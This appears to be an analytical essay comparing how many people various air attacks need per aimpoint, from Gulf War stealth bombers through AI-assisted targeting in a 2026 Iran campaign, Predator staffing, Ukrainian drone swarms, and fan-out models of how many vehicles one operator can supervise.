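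The 80% figure came from the Air Force. GAO got 55% by excluding the 535 of 1,677 reported hits that lacked video evidence or conflicted with other records. That is probably too harsh. For 360 of the reported hits, the records gave the distance by which the bomb had missed its aimpoint. Half of those distances were about 16 feet or less, close enough to wreck many targets, but the largest was 540 feet, and the Air Force had counted that as a hit too.

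At these rates, the 20 F-117s in the commission's example would have hit 15 to 22 of their 37 aimpoints, or 0.9 to 1.3 aircraft per aimpoint hit. The conventional package needed 12.7 aircraft per aimpoint even if it hit all three of its aimpoints. The F-117s' advantage in aircraft therefore falls from a factor of 23 to between 10 and 14, which is still large.

Results from the first night also weaken the multiplier of 16. Planners assigned the F-117s 60 bombs for 57 aimpoints at 37 targets. The pilots did not drop 13 of them and missed with another 16. They reported 31 hits, but the evidence for 16 of these was poor. The bombs hit only 57% of the targets. Counting only 57% of the 76 planned attacks would cut the multiplier to nine, but this assumes that every conventional attack succeeded, which is certainly wrong.

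GAO also found that the F-117s had more help than the Air Force had told Congress. EF-111s sometimes jammed radars for them, and some pilots believed F-15 fighters were close enough to intercept any Iraqi aircraft that threatened the F-117s. Each sortie needed at least two refuellings. On the first night, 167 other aircraft struck air defence targets.

In 1991 two Air Force generals testified that eight F-117s and two tankers could achieve the same results as 32 conventional bombers with unguided bombs and 43 supporting aircraft. Their example came from raids on a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. A force of 56 F-16s had attacked it on the third day of the war with very poor results, and a small group of F-117s did much better on the sixth. But F-117s returned on seven more nights, flying 48 sorties and dropping 66 bombs. Near the end of the war, analysts still recommended attacking four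 aimpoints if commanders wanted to eliminate the site completely.

One hit often wasn't enough to destroy a target. In a sample of targets with a single aimpoint, GAO found that aircraft dropped an average of four laser-guided bombs on each and never fewer than two. Some targets needed several bombs because they were hardened, but some received extra ones because damage reports were late or incomplete. At Tallil airfield, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, although video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a summary of the same evaluation, reports that aircraft used an average of more than 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed.

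### Several targets per aircraft

A few conventional aircraft were already attacking several targets per sortie in 1991. The Air Force claimed in a white paper, reproduced in Frontline's *Air Force Performance in Operation Desert Storm*, that pairs of F-15Es had on several occasions destroyed 16 tanks with 16 bombs. That is eight aimpoints per aircraft, or four per crew member. Claims about tanks need some caution, because Air Force analysts credited A-10 pilots with only a third of the tanks they claimed, and F-111F pilots with half, when there was no conclusive video.

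The B-2 could do this on a larger scale and through cloud. It carried 16 bombs fitted with the Joint Direct Attack Munition kit, which uses satellite navigation to steer a bomb to a set of coordinates, so nobody has to see the target or hold a laser on it. The Air Force began developing the kit after smoke and bad weather had interfered with laser-guided bombs in Iraq.

*The Future of the Bomber in an Air Superiority Role* describes the change through the experience of its author, Deaile, as a pilot. In 1991 he flew eleven missions as a B-52 copilot. On each mission, three bombers attacked one target, and his aircraft dropped 45 unguided bombs. In October 2001 he flew a B-2 to Afghanistan, where it dropped satellite-guided bombs on several targets in a single sortie.

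A B-2 with a crew of two could attack 16 aimpoints if each bomb had its own, or 0.06 aircraft and 0.13 crew members per aimpoint. Three B-52s with six people each would take 18 crew members for one target, but a B-52 target was typically a large area with many possible aimpoints, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Aircraft counts also leave out the distance flown, which affects how much crew time each aimpoint takes. Deaile's B-2 mission lasted 44 hours, so two people attacking 16 aimpoints would have taken 5.5 crew hours for each. The F-117s in the Gulf War averaged a little over five hours per mission. At that average, the raid by 20 F-117s on 37 aimpoints took about 2.7 pilot hours per aimpoint. The B-2 mission would therefore have needed far fewer aircraft but about twice as much crew time per aimpoint.

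Whole air campaigns changed more slowly than the best individual aircraft. According to Deaile, NATO flew 400 sorties against 40 targets on the first night of its 1999 war against Yugoslavia, and 120 of those sorties were strikes. That is three strike sorties and ten sorties of all kinds per target, about what conventional aircraft averaged in the plan for the first day in 1991. The B-2 was available by then, but most of the force was other aircraft, many of which still depended on lasers and clear skies. Deaile reports that precision weapons made up 9% of the total in the Gulf War, 35% in Yugoslavia and 70% in Afghanistan.

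### Which decisions left the cockpit

An aircraft can attack 16 aimpoints in one sortie only if someone has chosen and located all 16. Most of that work happens in an air operations centre, the headquarters that writes the daily air tasking order. In 1991 a single order covered the whole coalition, and Deaile says the daily orders launched more than 1,200 sorties.

Planners in 1991 gave F-117 pilots specific aimpoints, which the Air Force said might be a particular corner, vent or door of a building. Each pilot also had an individual plan, prepared with a computerised planning system, to keep the aircraft away from the most dangerous radars. After each night's attacks, analysts on the ground reviewed the video to decide which bombs had hit and which targets needed another attack.

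Headquarters also controlled how high aircraft flew. After losses at low altitude, Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who directed the planning, ordered coalition aircraft to stay above roughly 12,000 to 15,000 feet. The order protected crews but made their bombing less accurate. Some F/A-18 pilots were aiming from seven miles away, where even an aircraft hangar looked tiny.

In a conventional package, the mission commander still had to make sure in the air that jammers, escorts and bombers from several services arrived in the right order, and decide what to do if one group was late. F-117 pilots attacked alone and avoided using their radios because transmissions could give them away. They coordinated with the F-15 units each day before take-off. Stealth therefore moved much of the mission commander's job into the planning office, and probably made pilots harder to redirect once they were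 flying.

Crews kept much more freedom in the kill boxes, marked areas where they could search for targets and attack what they found. Controllers in EC-130E aircraft passed on news from commanders on the ground and told F-15E crews about other attacks nearby, so that the attacks didn't interfere with one another. JSTARS, a radar aircraft, directed F-15Es towards Iraqi missile launchers, so a crew could receive a target long after the tasking order had gone out.

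Coalition aircraft dropped about 78 million pounds of unguided bombs on targets in kill boxes, far more than on any other category that GAO examined. Crews chose what to hit there, but pilots told GAO that they sometimes couldn't tell a tank from a truck or see whether another aircraft had already destroyed a target.

The table shows who normally made each decision in three kinds of attack.

| Decision | F-117 with a laser-guided bomb | Aircraft in a kill box with unguided bombs | B-2 with a satellite-guided bomb and planned coordinates |
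|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Planners | Crew, within the box | Planners |
| Aimpoint | Planners | Crew | Planners |
| Moment of release | Pilot | Crew | Crew, within the plan |
| Steering after release | Pilot, with the laser | Nobody | The bomb, from its coordinates |

A pilot dropping a laser-guided bomb has to find the target on a screen and may notice that something is wrong. A crew can release a satellite-guided bomb above solid cloud without seeing the target, and if the planners chose the wrong building, an accurate bomb will hit it.

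The Tomahawk cruise missiles that the US Navy fired in 1991 give some idea of how often such planning errors happened, because a missile with no crew depends entirely on its instructions. According to a study cited by GAO, five of the missiles' 173 aimpoints served a different function from the one planners believed. Another five were mobile or too well protected for the warhead, and for twelve more the purpose of the attack was vague. If these groups don't overlap, planning problems affected 22 aimpoints, or about one in eight.

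Even in the B-2, the crew still made some decisions. Over Afghanistan, B-2 crews used radar to find and destroy Taliban aircraft on the ground. A planner, a controller or the crew can supply the coordinates a bomb needs.

The number of people on the ground fell much less than the number in the air. About 17,000 US Air Force personnel worked in maintenance in the Gulf War, roughly 31% of its people in the region, which implies a total of about 55,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a team of 2,000 people for targeting alone in 2003, the year the US invaded Iraq.

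### AI-assisted target lists

The Pentagon has tried to cut this ground staff with software. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to help analysts search drone video for objects of interest. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, comes mainly from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and gives commanders options for attacking them with the forces available. Stanley (2026), a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that much of the improvement came from better-organised work. Analysts had previously moved between eight unconnected screens and copied their results into slides.

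CSET reports that an Army corps used Maven in a demonstration to do with 20 people what had taken the 2,000 in 2003. This suggests a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the demonstration took place several years before the system's largest test, the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's figure for users of the software, but not how many of them select or check targets.

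U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, published running totals of targets struck. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) counted about 6,000, and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) counted more than 11,000. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total above 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) gives 1,000 for the first 24 hours. Dividing the increase between totals by the number of days elapsed gives an approximate daily rate.

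| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |

According to Newsmax, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. That fits the totals reasonably well.

The famous first-day figure is probably poor evidence of how fast AI can find targets, because staff could have prepared much of that day's list before the war. The number of targets that appeared during the fighting is a better measure. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put it at more than 4,000, LatestLY reported. That averages about 105 a day over 38 days.

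It isn't clear how much of this pace was due to AI. Manson's account of Maven's role relies on unnamed people familiar with the operations, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how well the system had performed. More aircraft, more guided weapons and weaker defences could also raise the number of targets struck per day.

CENTCOM also counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, or about one for each target. This ratio is hard to compare with the 9.5 sorties per conventional target attack in the 1991 plan. Rocket launchers on the ground and one-way attack drones also took part in the 2026 campaign, and "combat flights" may leave out tankers and other support. A target struck in 2026 may also not match a target attack in the 1991 plan.

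Officials say people remained in charge. CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI helped with the first screening of incoming data, which freed analysts for higher-level analysis and verification. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in remarks carried by DefenseScoop that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, even though AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* similarly distinguished supporting a strike decision from controlling it.

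These assurances establish that a human was in the loop, but not how closely that person could examine each target, which depends on the number of reviewers as well as the number of targets. A hypothetical team of 20 people, each working 12 hours a day, could spend about 14 minutes of one person's time on each target at 1,000 targets a day, and about 46 minutes at 310 a day. A team of 2,000 working the same hours could spend 24 person-hours on each target even at the higher rate. If AI lets a commander cut the staff a hundredfold while the number of targets stays high, careful human review becomes much harder, unless the software takes over work that added little to the review.

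Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, thinks the time for review is already too short. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to examine the intelligence and confirm that a target is military, and that mistakes will follow. He gave no measurements. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, is more favourable to AI but also argues that analysts must know when to question its recommendations.

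On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. News reports cite US officials who confirmed American involvement, and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November 2026, so it isn't yet clear how much each factor contributed. Outdated intelligence can mislead planners without any AI, as the misidentified Tomahawk aimpoints of 1991 show. But when software moves an old record onto a target list in seconds, people have fewer chances to notice that the record is old.

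Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing military work can make the same errors faster. He thinks checking the results of each strike matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He said militaries could also ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm, but rarely do.

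## Uncrewed aircraft in combat: how many people each one has needed

An uncrewed aircraft still needs people to fly it, watch its video, repair it and decide when it should fire. The most detailed staffing figures are for two American aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, which carry cameras and missiles and can circle over one place for many hours. Some drones used in more recent wars do part of this work themselves, but reliable staffing figures for them are much harder to find.

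### The people behind one Predator patrol

A Predator's pilot works with a sensor operator, who runs the camera. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector Vision and Enabling Concepts 2013-2038* lists a third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, who passes on new intelligence and in many squadrons sits in the same control station. All three may be thousands of miles from the aircraft. A separate crew at the airfield handles take-off and landing.

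The Air Force counts uncrewed operations in combat air patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. A patrol generally takes three aircraft in the region and a fourth at home for training, according to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*. The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about the same figure for both the Predator and the Reaper.

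Time magazine read the numbers of maintenance staff and analysts off a chart in the board's report. The number of pilots comes from Mathewson (2009), an Air Force briefing in which the allowance is ten per Reaper patrol. If there are as many sensor operators as pilots, the 170 people divide roughly as follows.

| Group | People per patrol |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 76 |
| Analysis of video and other data | 52 |
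| Pilots | 10 |
| Sensor operators | 10 |
| Everyone else | 22 |

Pilots and sensor operators would then make up 12% of the total, which fits Time's statement that they account for less than 15%.

These figures are approximate. For the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a much larger surveillance drone, Time gives 108 maintenance staff and 96 analysts per patrol. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the total was about 260 people, including some 160 analysts. That would leave about 100 people for everything else, fewer than Time's figure for maintenance alone, so the two counts must use different categories or come from different dates.

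A patrol of four aircraft needed 170 people, or about 42 per aircraft. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's totals for the war against Germany work out to about 46 per aircraft. The two counts cover different jobs, so their similarity is partly a coincidence, but they are no evidence that moving the crew to the ground greatly reduced the number of people an air force needed per aircraft.

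A popular comparison between drones and crewed fighters is unfair to drones because it sets a continuous patrol against a mission that lasts a few hours. A newspaper report quoted on an airline pilots' forum by UASIT and LivingInMEM (2012) gives 168 people for a Predator and fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission. One anonymous forum user objected that the Predator figure counts a whole squadron's staff, and that 20 people could keep one aircraft up for a day. The figure of 20 is unsupported, but the objection to the comparison is fair.

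### Why the ground staff grew

Much of the staffing is needed to keep watch around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so ten pilots sharing one seat would each spend about 17 hours a week at the controls, not counting time for training, briefings, leave or flying aircraft to and from the patrol area. Every other job that continues through the night must also be shared among several people.

The aircraft also produce far more video than their crews can study. According to the Defense Science Board, about a third of the staff for Air Force drones turned sensor data into intelligence, and still struggled to keep up. Growth in the Predator's data had raised the number of analysts needed by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

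The board also blamed the way the aircraft entered service. Commanders had rushed prototypes to Iraq and Afghanistan, and the designers had given little thought to which mental tasks a computer could take over. Planners had expected about 20 patrols for reconnaissance, but demand rose to 85 and included jobs the aircraft weren't designed for. When the software couldn't handle a new job, the usual remedy was to add people. The board estimated that letting the Predator take off and land by itself could have cut its operating costs by 30%.

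Demand raised the total further. The number of patrols rose from five in 2004 to 39 by December 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The U.S. Air Force planned for 65 by May 2014, and expected its drone force to grow from 2,100 people in 2005 to 9,900 in 2017. Spread over 65 patrols, 9,900 people would be about 152 each, reasonably close to 170. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that in 2020 the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets. General William Fraser, the service's vice chief of staff, had told reporters in 2009 that the systems were unmanned in name only, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*.

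Measures designed for bombing raids don't fit patrols well, because a patrol mostly watches. Keeping one pilot and one sensor operator on duty around the clock for a week takes 336 crew hours. If they attacked a single aimpoint in that time, it would take about 60 times as many crew hours as each aimpoint on the B-2 mission to Afghanistan. But the B-2's crew did not have to find their targets or confirm who was there. Arming a drone let the crew who had watched a person for days also make the attack, without handing the target to another aircraft and perhaps losing it.

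The crew rarely made that decision alone. During an attack they spoke directly to a controller with the ground troops. The controller could often see the same video, and analysts elsewhere could watch too. Such strikes used many people to support one decision about one aimpoint, which is the opposite of what swarm designers want.

### One pilot for four Predators

The Air Force tried early on to have each pilot fly several aircraft. DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four ship sorties* describes tests over southern Nevada in September 2005, with two Predators under one pilot for two days and then four under one pilot for two more. The system, called Multi-Aircraft Control, became operational in March 2006, and *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports a first sortie over the war zone in Iraq.

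The pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three circled near targets that weren't moving. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator to watch its video, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours*, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight. The system depended on no more than one aircraft urgently needing the pilot at a time.

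Multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot flies several aircraft at once, did not become the normal way to fly. At one point the Air Force had a single console for it, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to an undated item in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By May 2009 the service was again flying each Predator with its own crew, and its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, was asking for pilots to fly more than one, Hoffman (2009) reported in *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F*. In 2014 the Air Force still described multi-aircraft control as a capability under development. The study "Robotics on the Battlefield" was urging the service to develop it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Study Urges USAF Advance Use of Robotics*.

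The reason it stalled isn't clear. The rise in demand may have played a part, because a service short of crews has few to spare for testing and retraining. The work had also changed. Following a vehicle or supporting troops under fire takes a pilot's full attention, and a pilot with three other aircraft in the air can't assume that none of them will need attention at the same time.

Even complete success would have saved fewer people than the idea suggests. Mathewson's briefing compared drones with container ports, where automation had replaced four operators per crane with one operator for six cranes. It then set out a plan to fly 50 patrols with 150 pilots, instead of the 570 the existing system would need, 70 of them to fly aircraft to and from their patrol areas. Software would fly 25 patrols while 25 pilots monitored them, and the other 125 pilots would fly the remaining 25 patrols.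 If it takes ten pilots to keep one seat filled around the clock, each pilot on duty would fly two patrols at a time or monitor about ten automated ones.

The plan would save 420 pilots, or 74% of them. But 50 patrols take 8,500 people at 170 each, so the saving is only 5% of the staff. Cutting the same number of sensor operators as well would have raised the saving to about 10%. Mechanics and analysts were the larger groups, and their workload doesn't fall when one pilot takes on another aircraft.

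Air Force Special Operations Command revived the idea in a demonstration on 6 December 2023, when one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three Reapers (Roza, 2024, *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*). This was a larger reduction in crew than in 2006 because the sensor operator now had several aircraft too. Because it was a demonstration, it doesn't show how the crew would cope with several fights at once.

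### Small drones and Operation Spider's Web

The drones that now do most of the fighting in Ukraine are far smaller and cheaper than a Predator, but they need people for similar reasons. The Defense Science Board found that in 2012 even a small battlefield drone often had two operators, one to fly it and one to watch the video. The Straits Times reported an estimate of up to six people per drone, which includes maintenance.

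*Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024) examines what an army needs to use such drones in large numbers. Bronk and Watling, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London, inspected captured drones and interviewed Ukrainian operators. They count launch crews, mission planners, intelligence staff and software developers as parts of the weapon. In mid-2023 a new navigation or control system worked at its best for about two weeks, and within six to twelve weeks the enemy had usually learned to jam or deceive it. A drone unit therefore needs programmers who can keep changing the software. Bronk and Watling expect AI to shrink the planning teams, but it can't supply the current maps and intelligence that planning depends on.

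Recent wars offer six useful cases, though the public information on most of them is thin.

| Case | Drones | People controlling them | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, 2025 | About 100 | Reportedly one pilot each | Probably each attack |
| Swarmer's software in Ukraine | Usually 3 | 1 operator, or a crew of 3 | Target area, targets, order to attack |
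| Sine Engineering's Pasika in Ukraine | Unclear | Unclear | Waiting area and each target |
| Russia's V2U | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the order of priority |
| Iran's long-range drones, 2026 | Thousands over several weeks | Unclear | Probably the coordinates |

Operation Spider's Web is the largest of these with a reported staffing ratio. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in several time zones with roughly 100 small drones, which its agents had smuggled close to the bases in wooden containers. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), a legal commentary, says each drone reportedly had its own pilot, and calls the operation a feat of coordination more than of machine autonomy.

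If each drone had its own pilot, as reported, the attack had at least one person per aircraft, plus everyone who planned it, built the containers and moved them across Russia. The raid by 20 single-seat F-117s in 1991 also had one pilot per aircraft, but the drone pilots did not have to go near the target, and their aircraft were cheap enough to lose. A hundred people deciding separately is close to the opposite of one commander directing a hundred drones, though the attack might have looked like a swarm from one of the airbases. The report of one pilot per drone is uncertain because Ukraine has reasons to conceal how much of the flying was automated.

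### Drones that divide the work

According to The Straits Times, the Israel Defense Forces had used the first combat drone swarm four years earlier, in Gaza in 2021, to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated, so they may have divided the search among themselves or operators may have done it for them. The newspaper credits the drones with finding the groups rather than attacking them. The case is therefore weak evidence about how many people the swarm needed or who approved a strike.

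Software from the company Swarmer has been in use against Russian troops. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a typical group of three drones, with one scout that has a camera and two bombers that may each carry up to 25 small bombs.

The operator sets a zone for the drones to search. The scout sends back video with possible targets marked on it, and the operator chooses one and orders the attack. The software then decides which bomber goes first and when, based on each one's distance from the target, remaining battery and supply of bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed. The drones meet the usual definition of a swarm because they exchange information and divide the work.

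A human helps choose the target, but Swarmer's software takes over at least two other decisions. It allocates the bombers, as the mission commander circling overhead did at the Thanh Hoa bridge in 1965. It also decides when to stop the attack. Air forces have found it hard to judge from video whether a target is destroyed, even with trained analysts and plenty of time. If the software gets this wrong, it could waste bombs on a wreck or leave a working gun in place.

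The operator can abort a mission, but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, so that the link is harder for the enemy to interfere with. An order to stop could therefore be delayed by up to a minute, and in that time a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre.

The Straits Times describes one operator for the three drones, while *Drone Swarms Go to War* adds a planner and a navigator. Both could be right if only the operator gives orders during the attack. The group needs a third of a person per drone if only the operator is counted, and one person per drone if the full crew is. Spider's Web had the same ratio of pilots to drones as this full crew, although the Swarmer crew also does the planning.

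The software's advantage would come from larger groups, and the published numbers for these describe very different things.

| Status | Drones | Crew per drone if three people could still run it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use in combat | 3 | 1 |
| Largest successful test | 25 | 0.12 |
| Test in preparation | 100 | 0.03 |
| Design limit of the software | 690 | 0.004 |

The design limit of 690 drones is 230 times the size of the normal combat group. It describes how many drones the software should be able to manage, and does not show that three people could understand what that many drones were doing.

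Adding drones also saves less and less once ground staff come into the count. Suppose a crew of three controls n drones and each drone needs t people to load, launch and repair it. The total is then

people per drone = 3/n + t.

If t is 1, a group of three drones needs two people per drone, a group of 25 needs 1.12, and a group of 690 needs 1.004. Going from three drones to 25 cuts the staff per drone by 44%, but going from 25 to 690 cuts it by only another 10%. The value of 1 is invented, but any fixed need for mechanics gives the same pattern. That fixed need is also why Multi-Aircraft Control could have saved so little of the Predator's staff.

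Pasika, whose name means "apiary", is more modest. Sine Engineering of Lviv designed it for first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by watching video from an onboard camera. With Pasika, the drones fly themselves to an area chosen in advance and circle there, communicating with one another by radio, until the operator identifies a target and orders them to strike. The Air Force tried a similar arrangement with the Predator, in which three aircraft circled while the pilot dealt with the fourth, but Pasika's software handles much more of the flying.

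The operator still chooses every target, so Pasika mainly saves the time spent flying to the area and holding there. That could matter a great deal in a sudden attack, when a unit needs many drones within a few minutes. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Samosud told The Straits Times that Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. He did not say how many drones or operators were involved. The drones clearly communicate, but it is less clear whether they divide tasks among themselves, so Pasika may be closer to an organised queue of drones than to a swarm.

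### The gaps in reports from Ukraine

Much of the information on Swarmer and Pasika comes from their makers or from soldiers who use the products. The makers want orders and investment, and their largest numbers come from tests and designs. Soldiers have less to gain from exaggerating, but newspapers would be less likely to cover a unit that had tried the software and given up on it.

One Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used Swarmer's technology more than 100 times, which is good evidence that the software is more than a prototype. But his statement doesn't show how well the software works, because it doesn't include how many of the attacks succeeded or how often the drones lost contact, attacked the wrong thing or needed a person to take over.

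When GAO checked the F-117's records, it revised the hit rate from 80% down to 55%. It could do this because it had access to official files and six years to work. The war in Ukraine is still going on, and nobody outside the Ukrainian forces has published a comparable check on a drone swarm.

Combat reports also lack a fair comparison. Samosud thought Pasika did better than separately piloted drones, but commanders may give new equipment to their best crews or use it where the terrain suits it. A fair comparison would need similar units facing similar attacks, with and without the software, and a count of everyone involved, which armies at war have little reason to arrange.

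Who approved each attack is the hardest fact to establish. A statement that a human decides whether to use lethal force, like the American assurances about Iran, doesn't show how closely the operator looked. The logs that could show this are military secrets, and the side that holds them has an interest in how its conduct appears. The same logs are needed to settle questions of accountability.

Still, the public evidence consistently points to swarming on a small scale, which is how The Straits Times describes its use by several Ukrainian suppliers. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mostly because the radio networks that let large groups share data are hard to expand. In February 2025 a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms, and the government hoped to have the first in service by the end of that year. A few years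 of delay would not be surprising, but with so many companies working on swarms, the analysts' estimate could also prove too cautious.

### Weapons that receive their targets before launch

A weapon doesn't need an operator during flight if people choose the targets beforehand. Britain's Brimstone missiles work this way, following a preset order of priority. Because one decision to fire can cover several aimpoints, the number of aimpoints per decision-maker can rise even if the weapons don't communicate with each other.

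Each of Russia's V2U drones can take over a target that the one ahead has missed. To calculate the benefit, suppose three weapons attack three targets, each weapon has a 60% chance of destroying whatever it attacks, and a later weapon always recognises a miss.

| Target | Chance of destruction with a fixed order | Chance with takeover after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest priority | 60% | 94% |
| Second | 60% | 65% |
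| Third | 60% | 22% |
| Expected number destroyed | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Taking over missed targets moves the successes towards the top of the list without increasing the expected number destroyed. This helps a lot if the first target is an air defence radar and the third is a truck, but not if the targets are equally valuable. It also makes the result depend more heavily on whether the person who ranked the targets got the order right.

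A V2U can lose sight of the drone ahead, so it is optimistic to assume that every drone recognises a miss. There is no reliable public count of the people who prepare and launch a group of V2Us, and it isn't clear whether anyone can call one back. The drones may need fewer operators, but how many fewer can't be established from the available accounts.

Iran's drones in the 2026 war probably needed even less control in flight. By mid-March Iran had launched thousands of them at cities, airfields and oil facilities across the Middle East. They were larger than the quadcopters common in Ukraine, and many were probably of the Shahed type. Bronk and Watling describe the basic Shahed-136 as a propeller-driven drone that weighs about 200 kilograms, carries a 50-kilogram warhead to fixed coordinates and costs more than $30,000.

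A force can therefore launch thousands of drones without thousands of pilots, but those drones don't necessarily coordinate with one another as a swarm. Planners can make a salvo arrive together by working out routes and launch times in advance. Bronk and Watling note that this takes complicated planning, and that drones coordinating in flight would also need data links, which raise the cost of each drone. Much of the work shifts to the people who choose targets, plan routes, and transport and launch the drones. There is no reliable figure for how many such people Iran used.

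The United States also used one-way attack drones in that war, alongside aircraft, missiles and AI-assisted target lists. When a drone flies to fixed coordinates, the last human decision comes at launch, possibly hours before impact. An officer could order 100 of them against 100 aimpoints without supervising any of them in flight. If an ambulance stopped at one of those aimpoints after launch, a basic drone of this kind, which needs no camera, could not detect it, and nobody would be watching.

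## Models of how many aircraft one person can supervise

A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no attention after launch. But if a person has to approve its attack, the drone takes up some of that person's time, which limits how many drones one person can supervise. Researchers have tried to calculate this limit, called the fan-out, since the early 2000s. The original formula needs only two measurements but tends to overestimate the limit, and much of the later research is about why.

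### Fan-out from two times

Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must spend on one vehicle when it needs attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the vehicle can then work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, so each vehicle needs a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this fraction the robot attention demand and define fan-out (FO) as its inverse:

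FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

The 1 stands for the vehicle that the person is dealing with while the others work alone.

Suppose an operator supervises a group of armed drones and approves each attack. The operator takes 20 seconds to check and answer a request, and each drone sends its next request 300 seconds after its previous one is answered. Fan-out is 300/20 + 1 = 16. Each drone takes up 20 of every 320 seconds, or 6.25% of the operator's time, so 16 drones take up all of it. If the drones send their next requests after only 60 seconds, fan-out falls to 4.

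A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but takes its orders in formal logic. Writing the orders could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but that doesn't help if the robot needs to arrive quickly.

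Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea on people who guided simulated robots through mazes to find targets. In each test, eight people with 18 robots each raced for cash prizes. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress. They varied the robots' software but kept the controls the same. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off and kept going, and the most capable planned a route around the obstacles within range of their sensors.

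| Robot software | Fan-out with obstacles on 35% of the maze | Fan-out with obstacles on 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better software and an emptier maze together raised fan-out about sixfold. A smaller display that forced people to scroll cut fan-out from 5.11 to 3.97 for the planning robots. Making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut it from 4.44 to 1.62, so numbers from slow ground robots may not apply to aircraft. Published group sizes range from one or two robots in a maze to 100 in a field trial. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues consider it impractical to define one limit for all tasks and interfaces (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026).

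Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. This consistently gave numbers too high to fit the formula. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and gave closer goals to robots they didn't trust.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below it as the two times diverge. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the newer model was also more accurate in a different task. In the approval example, an operator who doesn't trust the drones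 to work alone for 300 seconds might check each one after 140. The simple formula then gives a fan-out of 8, even if the drones could work alone for the full 300 seconds.

### Requests that arrive together

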